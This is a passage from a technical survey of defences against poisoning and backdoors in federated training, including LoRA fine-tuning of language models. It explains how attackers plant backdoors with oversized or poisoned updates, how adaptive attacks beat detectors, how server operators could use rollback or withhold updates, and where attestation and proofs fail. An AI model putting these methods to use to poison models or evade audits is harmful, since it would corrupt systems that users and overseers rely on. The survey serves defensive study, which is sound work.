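| Group testing, by Xhemrishi and colleagues | Wrong labels | 33% | No |
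| SLVR, by Choi and colleagues | Noise, reversed updates and wrong labels | 20% | Yes |

The DDFed researchers say they set out to add privacy to existing defences and did not try to defeat the latest attacks. Bendoukha and colleagues leave more complex attacks for future work.

Choi and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the defence and its public settings. They also let malicious devices choose any score that depended on their own samples, which is more power than a real attacker would probably have. The table gives the model's accuracy after 500 rounds with 10 percent of devices malicious:

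| Task | SLVR, strongest ordinary attack | SLVR, adaptive attack | Length limit based on the median, adaptive attack | Best of four simpler defences, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 97.4% | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| Clothing | 86.5% | 83.0% | 70.9% | 79.8% |
| House numbers | 86.8% | 83.6% | 19.8% | 43.1% |
| Photos | 77.2% | 73.3% | 21.8% | 29.1% |

Under adaptive attacks, SLVR scored at most about 4 percentage points lower than under ordinary attacks. The length limit worked about as well as SLVR against ordinary attacks, but on the two harder tasks it failed almost completely against adaptive ones. A test with fixed attacks can therefore make a weak defence look strong, which is a reason to be cautious about the other three systems' good results. The adaptive attackers tried only to make the model worse in general, so this comparison did not test SLVR's resistance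 to hidden backdoors.

### What each score or sum reveals

In DDFed, every device sees all the scores, and the server learns which devices the majority excluded. The scores come from the last layer, which the researchers chose because it reflects the mix of labels in a device's data, so a score could hint at that mix to other devices. To prevent this, the server adds noise before calculating the scores, and the researchers found that even strong noise did not disrupt detection. Their formula has one noise term per round. If the server adds the same noise to every device's weights, all the scores shift by the same amount. That would explain why the selection still works, but the differences between the scores would remain visible.

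Group sums reveal more than a single sum over all the devices, and overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests. If one group were {1, 2, 3} and another {1, 2, 3, 4}, the server could subtract the first sum from the second to get device 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection depends on the smallest number of devices left in any combination of the sums. That number is three for the three groups in the six-device example, four for their 15-device arrangement, and six for a second arrangement with 30 devices in 12 groups. Each device is therefore only as well hidden as it would be in ordinary secure aggregation with that many participants.

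Combining the updates from four devices gives little assurance by itself that their training text can't be recovered. If each device takes one training step on 32 examples, the average of their updates is the same as one update from a batch of 128, the largest size from which Chen and colleagues rebuilt text. Their attack might not work on every group sum, however.

SLVR reveals only the final sum as long as fewer than half the nodes are dishonest. The tested version had three nodes, so two of them working together could reconstruct every update and every sample. The samples are actual training examples, which federated learning normally keeps on the device. A hospital might accept this if independent organisations ran the nodes, but it would have to trust them with parts of its patients' records.

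The encrypted classifiers reveal no scores, but they adapt property inference, a type of attack that deduces facts about training data from a model. Earlier researchers used it to infer users' gender or political views from their updates. Here the server uses the result only as an encrypted weight. Bendoukha and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and runs the agreed classifier, but their design does not require the server to prove that it does.

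Both homomorphic systems also keep the combined model encrypted on the server during training, and only the devices decrypt it. To test the model between rounds, a developer would need the devices to send back a decrypted copy.

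## Proving or attesting that a device trained correctly

The checks described so far examine the update itself. The server can also verify that the device produced the update by running the approved training program, starting from the current shared model. This rules out a hand-made update without the server having to read it. As evidence, the device can supply a zero-knowledge proof about its training or a signed statement from sealed hardware about the software it is running.

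### Proving a training step

Before training starts, the device commits to its data, and the server publishes the starting weights and the training program. The device then trains and proves that running this program on the committed data produces the update it is sending. The proof has to cover every part of each training step: computing the model's outputs, calculating how each weight contributed to the error, and changing the weights.

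Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which proof systems usually check with a method called sumcheck. Suppose one entry of a matrix product is 2 · 5 + 3 · 1 = 13. The device draws a straight line through the left-hand factors, 2 and 3, and another through the right-hand factors, 5 and 1. The lines are A(X) = 2 + X and B(X) = 5 − 4X, and their product gives the two terms of the sum, 10 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. The device sends this product as a formula:

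g(X) = 10 − 3X − 4X²

The server checks that g(0) + g(1) is 13, then picks a random number, say 6, for which g(6) is −152. The device uses its commitments to prove that A(6) is 8 and B(6) is −19, and 8 · (−19) is −152. If the device had claimed a total of 14, it would have needed to send a different formula, which could match the true product for at most two values of X. Real systems choose X from so many numbers that the server would almost never pick one of those two. For longer sums, the method halves the number of terms in each round, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The full version also hides the values that the server checks here.

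Some functions in a language model cannot be computed by adding and multiplying alone. For these, all parties agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the device proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### Two systems for adapters

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to LoRA fine-tuning of large language models. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, proves that every part of a training step was computed correctly while hiding the base model, the adapter and the training data. They tested it on six Llama and OPT models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one data-centre GPU and a single training example per step.

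*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves which data the training used. The trainer publishes hashes of the starting model, the training settings and the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint, and the dataset's hash changes if anyone alters a single example. Each step's proof shows that the step used examples from that dataset and the declared settings. The proof also includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the trainer can't skip or reorder steps. The system then merges the proofs for all steps into one.

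| | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Six, with 3 to 13 billion weights | Not named |
| Hardware for proving | One GPU with 80 GB of memory | Two to four such GPUs |
| Examples per step | 1 | 64 |
| Time to prove one step | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 16.8 s at rank 8, 31.2 s at rank 16 |
| Time to check | 1.9–3.7 s per step | 0.008 s per step, 0.18 s for a whole run |
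| Size | Commitments of 136–233 MB, proof size not given | 220 KB per step, 4.1 MB for a whole run |
| Tested on a phone? | No | No |

The second system looks far faster. At rank 8, it takes less than 1/400 of VeriLoRA's best time per training example, even when the time for VeriLoRA's commitments is excluded. But Akgül and colleagues do not name their base model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model. Even at this speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days. The rounding that the proofs require also made the model slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2 to 3 percent.

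VeriLoRA's short checking times may not hold for long inputs either. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured the system again in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*; Wang had also worked on VeriLoRA. For a 13-billion-weight model and an input of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 327 seconds and 45 gigabytes of memory. Across their tests, checking took 14 to 31 percent as long as proving, which would be at least 45 seconds for that step.

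These are still large improvements. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier. But proving is still impractical on phones. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes roughly 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as to run it. At that ratio, proving one of Geyko and colleagues' 3-minute training runs on an iPhone would take about 50 hours, if the proof fitted into the phone's memory. A hospital with its own GPU server could realistically prove a short training run.

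### Recalculating a random sample

Checking only some of the steps takes much less work. Akgül and colleagues simulated 200 devices and had the server verify 10 percent of their steps. Within two rounds, the detection rate for devices that had changed the learning rate was above 99 percent.

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proofs with recalculation. Each device commits to its data and its update before it learns whether it will be audited. A committee of computers then repeats a random sample of the training steps on secret-shared data, which no single member can read. The committee's results never match the device's exactly, because the committee and the device round numbers differently. Su and colleagues therefore measured the difference over 100 honest steps and set the largest allowed difference somewhat above the largest they saw.

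They tested this rule on a small image classifier and two language models, the larger with 0.6 billion weights. It rejected every attack and no honest steps. They also tried attackers who knew the rule and searched for an update that would pass it while turning a correct answer into a wrong one. These attackers succeeded in up to 90.5 percent of attempts on the image classifier and 7 percent on the larger language model when the only check was a limit on the update's length. They never succeeded against recalculation, which allows only updates very close to the correct one.

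For a network with 61,700 weights and 5,000 training steps, the researchers estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would take about 3.4 hours, while recalculating every step would take 32 minutes and recalculating 1 percent of the steps would take 19 seconds. However, their tests of attacks assumed that the committee audited every step. At an audit rate of 1 percent, a device that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63 percent chance of being caught, but one that cheats once has only a 1 percent chance. An oversized update can plant a backdoor in a single round, so random audits would not replace a limit on the length of updates.

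Su and colleagues propose requiring a deposit for each device, which is forfeited if the device fails an audit. This should discourage a company from skipping work to save money. It would work less well for phone owners, who are unlikely to pay to help train a keyboard model, or against attackers who value a backdoor more than the deposit.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. It can vouch for the software it runs through remote attestation, which takes five steps:

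1. The server sends the device a new random number.
2. The sealed hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the hardware's maker has certified.
4. The server checks the certificate and the signature, which show that the statement comes from genuine hardware. The random number shows that the statement is not an old one.
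5. The server compares the hash with that of the approved program and accepts the update only if they match.

In *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, the hash covers the operating system's core and the machine's startup settings as well as the training program. Attestation there lets participants check the server. Google also uses attestation for this purpose in a new system that moves training into sealed servers (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Intel designed its open-source framework OpenFL so that the server can validate the code running on participants' own machines.

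Attestation adds far less work than a proof, but sealed hardware often can't train a large model because most of it is in CPUs, and large models need GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the sealed hardware holds the model, adds the noise for differential privacy and leaves the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The sealed hardware then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check the GPU's results.

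A hash shows which program the device loaded, but an attacker might still interfere while the program runs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system built to detect such interference. Sentinel adds instructions to the training program that log each jump from one part of the code to another and each change to important values such as weights, gradients and error. A recorder inside the sealed hardware stores these logs and signs them at the end of the round. The server then checks that the program followed an expected path and that, for example, the weights changed only in the steps meant to change them.

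In tests on Raspberry Pi computers, whose Arm processors include a sealed area called TrustZone, training took 9 to 20 percent longer and used less than 1 percent more memory. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. The tests used small networks trained on at most 256 examples, so the overhead for a language-model adapter is unknown.

The attacks tested either redirected the program to a malicious training routine or replaced a finished update. The resulting backdoors worked on 8 to 71 percent of test inputs containing the trigger under plain averaging, depending on the task, and on none under Sentinel. No detector that compares updates did as well, and the result held even when the devices had very different data. But both attacks tampered with the running program, which is what the recorder monitors.

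As published, Sentinel sends the server a readable update with each report, so it does not work with secure aggregation. The hardware could perhaps sign a commitment to the update instead, which would link the report to a masked update.

### What Apple and Google certify

Phone makers already offer app developers a simpler kind of attestation, mainly to prevent fraud. On Android, a developer's server can ask Google whether an app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises and whether it is running on a genuine, certified device. Developers can also ask whether the device has recent security updates, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, since May 2025 a phone with Android 13 or later passes the device check only if its hardware confirms that the phone started with approved system software.

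Apple's App Attest service gives each copy of an app its own key. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* describes how the key is bound to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chips. The developer's server sends a challenge and verifies the statement it receives about the key. The app can later sign important messages with the same key, and Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives the example of a request to download paid content. A developer could require such a signature on every model update.

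Neither company certifies what an app calculated or what data it used. If the app includes the approved training program and the phone's system is not compromised, a developer can reasonably infer that the program ran as written. However, Apple's presenter said in a 2026 session that "a compromised device can still pass attestations", and Lou asked Apple to explain this remark in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*. A device might also supply attestations for use elsewhere. To help developers detect this, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys a device has attested in 30 days (*App Attest로 앱 보호하기*, 2026, the Korean page for the session).

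These services are probably most useful for keeping out fake devices. If every participant had to be a genuine phone, replacing the 11 million fake devices in the earlier example with real phones would cost about $275 million instead of $11 million, at the $25 per phone suggested by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Brokers would lower that price if developers failed to detect them.

### Correct training on poisoned data

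Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 10, and multiplies each input by it. The training program moves the weight halfway towards the value that would give the correct answer. A hospital has one record, with input 1 and correct answer 14, so the weight moves to 12 and the hospital's update is 2. If somebody had changed the answer in the record to 20 before training, the weight would have moved to 15 and the update would have been 5.

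The hospital's computer commits to the altered record and runs the approved program. Its proof of training is valid because the program does produce an update of 5 from an answer of 20. The sealed hardware signs a statement with the correct hash, since nobody changed the program. If a committee repeats the calculation, it also gets 5. With a length bound of 6, the proof of length also passes. The hospital may not know that anything is wrong.

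Su and colleagues say that their system does not prevent this. One of the attacks they stopped also involved wrong labels, but the device swapped them after committing to its data, so the recalculation gave a different update. Sentinel has the same limit. It makes the data read-only once the program has loaded them, and its researchers did not test data poisoned earlier.

| What happened | Proof of every step | Random audit | Attestation with Sentinel |
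|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrote the update by hand | Detected | Detected if audited | Detected |
| Somebody altered the program or its settings | Detected | Detected if audited | Detected |
| Somebody changed the data after the device had committed to them or loaded them | Detected | Detected if audited | Detected |
| The data were already poisoned | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to create a backdoor. The devices in those experiments all trained as instructed, so all would have passed a check that they had trained correctly.

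Restricting an attacker to poisoned data still makes an attack harder. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, an attacker who could only alter data needed 50 times as many devices as one who could write updates by hand. Much of the advantage of writing updates by hand came from making them oversized, which a proof that each update is within a length limit would also stop. In tests by Su and colleagues, attackers often found harmful updates within the length limit, which suggests that writing updates by hand helps an attacker even when their length is limited.

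Verified training also supports Xie and colleagues' guarantee for single poisoned examples, which depends on each device clipping and adding noise as instructed. If the approved program includes these steps, a proof or a sound attestation ensures that the device carried them out, though the guarantee remains weak.

A proof about the trained model can reveal some problems that a proof about its training misses. In the system by Liang and colleagues, a trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test text. The trainer then proves how well the model does on that text without revealing the weights. The test could measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests, so it could expose a device that had trained the model on data that made it comply. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with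 13 billion, although these times do not cover a complete proof. The auditor still has to know what to test for, so the test would miss a backdoor whose trigger the auditor doesn't know.

### Tying the data to a source

A commitment fixes the data without showing that they are accurate, but it makes a later investigation easier. If the combined model turns out to be faulty, an investigator could ask the hospital to open its commitment, and the hospital could not substitute a cleaner dataset. This would restore some of the ability to trace faults, which secure aggregation removes, but it would also show the investigator private records.

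Akgül and colleagues go further by including each example's source and licence in the commitment. The trainer can then prove that it used only permitted sources, or that no more than a set share of the examples came from one category, without revealing which examples it used. In one of their simulations, the rules capped medical text at 5 percent. A similar cap on any single public collection would limit the damage if somebody had poisoned it. The cap would have to be low, because in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a backdoor usually worked when 2 percent of every device's data was poisoned.

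The source labels are only as reliable as whoever writes them. It would be more secure for the source to sign each record when it creates it. A hospital's scanner could sign its images, for example, and the approved program could refuse any image without a valid signature. Nobody could then invent a scan or alter one unnoticed. But a doctor usually adds the diagnosis afterwards, and the doctor's signature would show who made the diagnosis but not whether it is correct. A dishonest hospital could also train only on a misleading selection of genuine scans, unless the rules required it to use all of them.

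Text on phones is harder to certify. A keyboard could sign what its owner types, but it would also produce a valid signature for anything an attacker types.

### Broken hardware and excluded phones

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware behind it, and researchers have published many attacks on sealed hardware. Some extract secrets by measuring side effects such as timing or power use. Others cause processor errors or intercept signals between the processor and memory. Several require physical access, and these are a bigger problem for phones than for servers in a guarded data centre, because an attacker can buy the phone. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that Sentinel protects against physical attacks.

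If attackers extract a signing key, they can sign a statement that any device is running the approved program, and the server can't tell it from a genuine one. The maker can cancel the key once somebody discovers the theft, but by then the updates that relied on it are part of the combined model, and under secure aggregation the server can't subtract them. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the maker in this way, because their security comes from mathematics, but they take far more computation.

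A bound on the length of each update is worth keeping even when every device has passed attestation, because it still limits what each false participant can do if the hardware fails.

Stricter checks also exclude more honest people. According to VeridiumID's *Device integrity*, a phone may fail Google's standard device check if it has an unrecognised version of Android, an unlocked bootloader (which lets the owner install other system software) or no certification from its manufacturer. Some people install another version of Android because they care about privacy. Requiring recent security updates would also exclude phones that their makers no longer support, whose owners are likely to have less money. Google estimated that the stricter device check of May 2025 would affect about 0.4 percent, but that figure covers only that one change, on newer versions of Android.

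The excluded people can still use the finished model, but it will have learned less from their writing. If they tend to speak particular languages or live in particular regions, its mistakes will be concentrated in those languages and regions, and a reviewer who tests the model with data from certified phones may not notice. A developer could instead accept updates from uncertified phones but set a tighter bound on their length, which lets the model learn from these updates while limiting their influence.

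## What deployed systems show

Most of the checks described so far exist only as prototypes. Google, by contrast, has trained its phone keyboard on users' typing for years and has published a good deal about how. Until recently, the phones computed the updates themselves. In September 2026, Google reported a new system in which phones send encrypted training examples to servers with trusted execution environments, which do the training.

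### Training on the phone

In the earlier system, a phone could take part only while charging and on an unmetered network. It downloaded the current model, trained it on its owner's typing, clipped the update and sent it back. Xu and colleagues combined at least 6,500 updates per round, for models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. They found that a clipping bound of 5 worked well for British English. With that bound, one honest phone could move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008.

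The server then added noise that was linked to the noise from earlier rounds, so that some of it cancelled out and less built up in the model. With this method, the privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part, so a timer kept phones from returning for two to six days.

Only two of more than twenty models used secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably. For the others, Google relied on its own access rules. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a training service, run by a separate team, that combined updates immediately without storing them or letting anyone see them. Engineers could examine the combined model after each round. Each phone also sent an attestation token to keep out networks of hijacked machines. The token did not identify the phone, and the service discarded it and the phone's internet address before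 combining the updates.

A reviewer at Google could not have traced a fault to a phone, even in the models trained without secure aggregation. Google could have changed its rules to allow tracing in those models, whereas secure aggregation would have prevented it as long as the server followed the protocol.

### Sending encrypted examples instead

In the new system Daly and colleagues describe, a phone prepares training examples from its owner's typing, encrypts them and uploads them once. Sealed servers later train the model on examples from millions of phones. The developer receives only the results the training program releases after adding noise for differential privacy.

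A key service controls who can decrypt the examples. It runs on a group of sealed machines that all keep the same records, so the keys survive if one machine fails. The service gives the phone a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The matching decryption key stays inside sealed hardware.

Each upload is tied to an access policy, a list of everything that may process the data. The policy contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that runs it. The program in Daly and colleagues' example sets a maximum privacy loss, ρ = 0.58, and stops if training would exceed it. When a server requests the decryption key, the key service uses remote attestation to check that the server is running the listed software. A server running different software gets no key and cannot read the uploaded data.

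Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log that nobody can alter without being noticed. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this stops Google from secretly giving some phones a weaker policy. Anyone can read the log, find the published source code, build the software from it and check that the hashes match.

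Google had already used this design for simpler tasks. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that in two days the system found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. The older method took weeks and often missed new words in languages with few users.

### More phones and less noise

For a Japanese keyboard model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, and the earlier system used data from 8.5 million of them. Another 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so phones rarely failed to finish.

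The new system also treats phones more evenly. The earlier one favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so their owners had more influence on the model.

Having all the examples in advance makes it easier to protect privacy, because the program can space out the rounds that use each phone's data. The earlier system could control this spacing only roughly, with its timer. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, the most times a phone could take part fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between appearances rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The program can therefore add less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

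Google tested an English model from the new system on its users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and how often people changed words. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model, and it took three weeks to train instead of two months. At the lower ρ, the certificate in the earlier example still does not cover even one malicious phone.

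So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million weights this way. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need sealed servers with GPUs and faster communication between machines.

### What a malicious phone can still do

Phones now upload examples instead of updates, and the sealed program computes and clips every update. A phone therefore cannot submit an oversized update or skip the clipping, so it should no longer be able to carry out model replacement. This is an inference from the design, because Daly and colleagues report no poisoning test. If the sealed hardware works as intended, phones do not need to prove an update's length or show that they trained correctly.

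A phone can still upload poisoned data. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service does not block fake inputs. Differential privacy prevents somebody from using fake uploads to isolate a real user's data, but those uploads can still teach the model something harmful.

Suppose an attacker altered the data on 0.1 percent of the phones, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Of the 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model, 17,800 would be poisoned, or six or seven in an average round of 6,500. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, which did not clip updates, an attacker who could only alter data needed a much larger share of devices for a backdoor that worked half the time. Attacking the keyboard with 0.1 percent of phones would therefore probably be harder, but nobody has published a test of it.

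The new design could also allow defences that secure aggregation rules out. The sealed program can read every example and every update, so it could compare them and discard suspicious ones without showing them to anyone. Cheu and colleagues already run a language model inside sealed servers to sort users' text, one upload at a time, and release only noisy totals. A similar program could count how many uploads contain a phrase a reviewer finds suspicious.

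Such defences would be no more reliable than the detectors tested earlier, and they would complicate the privacy guarantee. If a filter compares phones with one another, removing one phone's data may change which other phones' data it keeps, so the program would have to add enough noise to mask those changes too. Noise would also hide small counts. If the noise had a standard deviation of 50, a reviewer could not tell whether ten phones had sent the phrase or none.

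Tracing a fault is still difficult. Google can currently see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. This could help narrow a search, but Daly and colleagues are considering hiding the selection to strengthen the privacy guarantee. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example. With that limit, an investigator who found a fault two months after training could no longer decrypt the data that caused it.

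### What outsiders can check

In the earlier system, a phone's owner could in principle, with great effort, inspect the app but could not verify what Google's servers did. Now anyone can read the training program and check how it limits privacy loss.

Outsiders cannot check the data, and some of the processing may also be secret. While the program runs, the developer can load settings and a private method for preparing each user's examples. An auditor can confirm that these additions do not weaken the privacy guarantee, but the additions can still change what the model learns. For instance, a private step that discarded all messages in one dialect would satisfy the guarantee but make the model worse for people who write in that dialect.

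| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone sends | A clipped update | Encrypted training examples |
| Where clipping happens | On the phone | In the sealed program |
| Could a phone send an update written by hand? | Yes | No |
| Could a phone use poisoned data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can reviewers read the data or single updates? | No | No |
| Can reviewers test the combined model? | Yes | Yes |
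| Can outsiders check the server's program? | No | Yes, except for anything loaded later |

### Restarting the program or withholding data

Sealed hardware protects a program while it runs, but the machine's operator decides when the program starts and which data it receives. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a dishonest operator could misuse this control in systems where devices send encrypted updates to a sealed server.

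One danger is rollback, which means restarting the program from an older saved state. Suppose a sealed server averages the updates 2, −1 and 5 and releases the result, 2. The operator then returns the program to the start of the round, withholds the third update, and gets 0.5. All three updates sum to 6 and the first two sum to 1, so the operator learns that the third was 5.

An operator can also bias the model by withholding updates. In one simulation, the operator let through only 20 of the usual 50 updates each round. In another, it excluded devices that held a particular kind of image, such as photos of trucks, and the researchers measured accuracy only on images of that kind.

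| What the operator did | Photos, one sealed server | Photos, DIST-FL | Second image set, one sealed server | Second image set, DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the number of updates | 72.0% | 86.6% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Excluded one kind of image | 12.5% | 84.0% | 15.2% | 81.6% |

DIST-FL, a system proposed by Wu and colleagues, spreads the work over several sealed servers. One server leads each round, but it must get confirmation from more than half of the servers before combining the updates, and the others send it any updates it is missing. A shared record prevents anyone from repeating a round. According to the abstract, this matches the performance of a single sealed server, but training took about 2,350 seconds instead of 1,210. The design depends on honest operators controlling more than half of the servers, which offers little reassurance if one company runs them all.

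Wu and colleagues also assessed the design behind Google's 2026 system, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024). They judged that the design prevented repeated rounds but not biased selection. They did not assess the 2026 system itself.

In the 2026 system, the key service records which saved state belongs to the latest released result. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it fails during round 206, it can restart from any state saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Restarting from an earlier state would produce a second version, with different noise, of a model that Google had already received. Somebody could reduce the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 such versions.

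The 2026 system seems to offer less protection against withheld data. Daly and colleagues describe no check that every upload reaches the training program. An operator could leave out most uploads from one region without breaking the privacy guarantee or changing the public log. An outside reviewer would have to detect the bias by testing the finished model on text from that region.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes using phones to help prevent rollback. In each round, randomly chosen phones check the server's record of earlier rounds, and the sealed program combines the updates only if those phones approve the record. A dishonest server might control some phones, but it cannot arrange for them to be chosen. With suitable settings, the chance of a false record being approved is about one in 100 million.

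### Meta, Apple and Google's newer protocol

*Papaya* (2021) introduced Meta's production system of the same name. Phones compute their own updates, so a malicious phone could fabricate one. Each phone masks its update with random numbers, encrypts the seed that generated them, and sends the encrypted seed to sealed hardware. Phones can report at different times, so slow ones do not delay the rest. Eichner and colleagues note that Papaya does not let outsiders verify its privacy. Wu and colleagues consider it vulnerable to rollback and biased selection because its design assumes that the server follows the protocol.

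Meta has a separate system for statistics. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes its sealed servers, which only add up the phones' reports, drop results below a threshold and add noise. A program this short is easier to audit than a full training program. Meta tested the system on nearly 100 million Android devices.

Apple has trained models across its devices for Siri's speech recognition and for its keyboard. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple's system encrypts updates with keys that last one round, sums the updates in memory and applies differential privacy. Apple had not published its phone or server code, so outsiders could not verify these protections as they can with Google's new system.

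In May 2026, Google announced a protocol that combines sealed hardware with secure aggregation. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain that each phone sends one encrypted message and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. The sealed servers never see individual values, so a hardware flaw would not expose those values. Earlier secure aggregation protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages.

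Google is using this protocol to measure how well Android's SafetyCore, a service that helps detect unwanted content, works on people's phones, not to train models. If Google later used it for training, the sealed servers could no longer read and compare individual updates, so the extra protection for users would make a reviewer's job harder. The announcement also describes no proof that the value from each phone is within bounds.

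### Where companies tune large language models

Google's keyboard language models each have at most about 10 million weights. No company appears to have published an account of fine-tuning a language model with billions of weights across its users' phones in a production service.

*MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports that developers of personal assistants still mostly fine-tune models on servers and use phones only to run them. Limited memory is one reason. *SMELL* (2026) estimates that training a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on inputs of 16,000 tokens takes about 145 gigabytes of memory, while the devices it considers have 16 to 32.

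A company can instead train on artificial examples, as Google did for its proofreading feature. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter for Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones. To make the examples, they had a larger Gemini model insert grammatical errors into clean sentences and then try to correct them. They kept an example only if the correction matched the original sentence, then added typing errors, which gave them about 1.2 million examples.

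Users' data affected only how much each example counted. The researchers trained a model with about 8 million weights on public text, then trained a copy further on users' phones with differential privacy. Let S_p be the average log-likelihood that the public model gives to the words of a sentence, and S_f the same score from the copy. A higher score means that the model finds the sentence more natural. The example's weight is

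w = 0.01 + 1.99 · σ(40.64 · S_f − 30.44 · S_p − 1.59)

so sentences that resemble users' typing count for more. In live tests, the whole method improved key measures by 2.47 to 7.18 percent.

As Xu and Zhang (2025) note in *Synthetic and federated*, this arrangement is easier to review because the developer can read every training example. Poisoned data on phones could not add a sentence to the large model's training set, but it could still affect how much weight each sentence gets. For example, if S_p is −4, a sentence with S_f = −2.9 gets a weight of about 1.82, and one with S_f = −3.1 gets about 0.02. An attacker who slightly changed the small model's scores could almost remove some examples or make others count much more. A developer could look for this by comparing the weights with those from an earlier version of the small model.

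Apple announced a related approach for its language features in 2025. Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone finds the summary closest to a few of its recent emails, and Apple uses differential privacy to learn which summaries are matched most often. A malicious phone can influence the result, but it cannot send Apple a model update or text of its own.

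### Why a lack of known attacks proves little

Google's accounts of its keyboard training mention no poisoning attack, and no confirmed attack on any other company's deployed federated system seems to be public. Such attacks may never have happened, because anyone who controls many phones has more profitable uses for them.

Developers might not notice an attack, because live tests like Google's measure averages such as typing speed. If a trigger phrase came up on 350 of the 3.5 million phones in a test group, or 0.01 percent, it would hardly change any average. The systems also discard or hide the updates, addresses and examples that an investigator would need. If developers noticed only one attack in twenty, they would have about a 60 percent chance of missing ten in a row.

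People try to poison systems that learn from users. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google could see these false reports, but a similar campaign against a system with hidden updates might leave no visible trace.

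The agricultural system in *Private Computation Space* has monitored soil nitrogen in New York for six months and predicted water loss from soil and plants at ten California weather stations for ten months. The paper assumes that no participant is malicious, because participants use the model themselves and would suffer from its errors. This is a reasonable argument that they won't try to make the model worse overall, but an attacker could add a backdoor that doesn't affect their own predictions. A broken sensor could also harm the model without anyone intending it.

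### Rules for models that change after approval

Regulators already have rules for some AI systems that keep changing. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. In the United States, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the future changes, assesses their risks, and explains how the maker will manage data and retrain, test and release each version. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each.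 A keyboard would not normally fall under either set of rules, but a diagnostic model that hospitals train together could. Its developer could document the training program and test each version even if the hospitals' updates were hidden, but would find it much harder to show that the data behind each version were sound.
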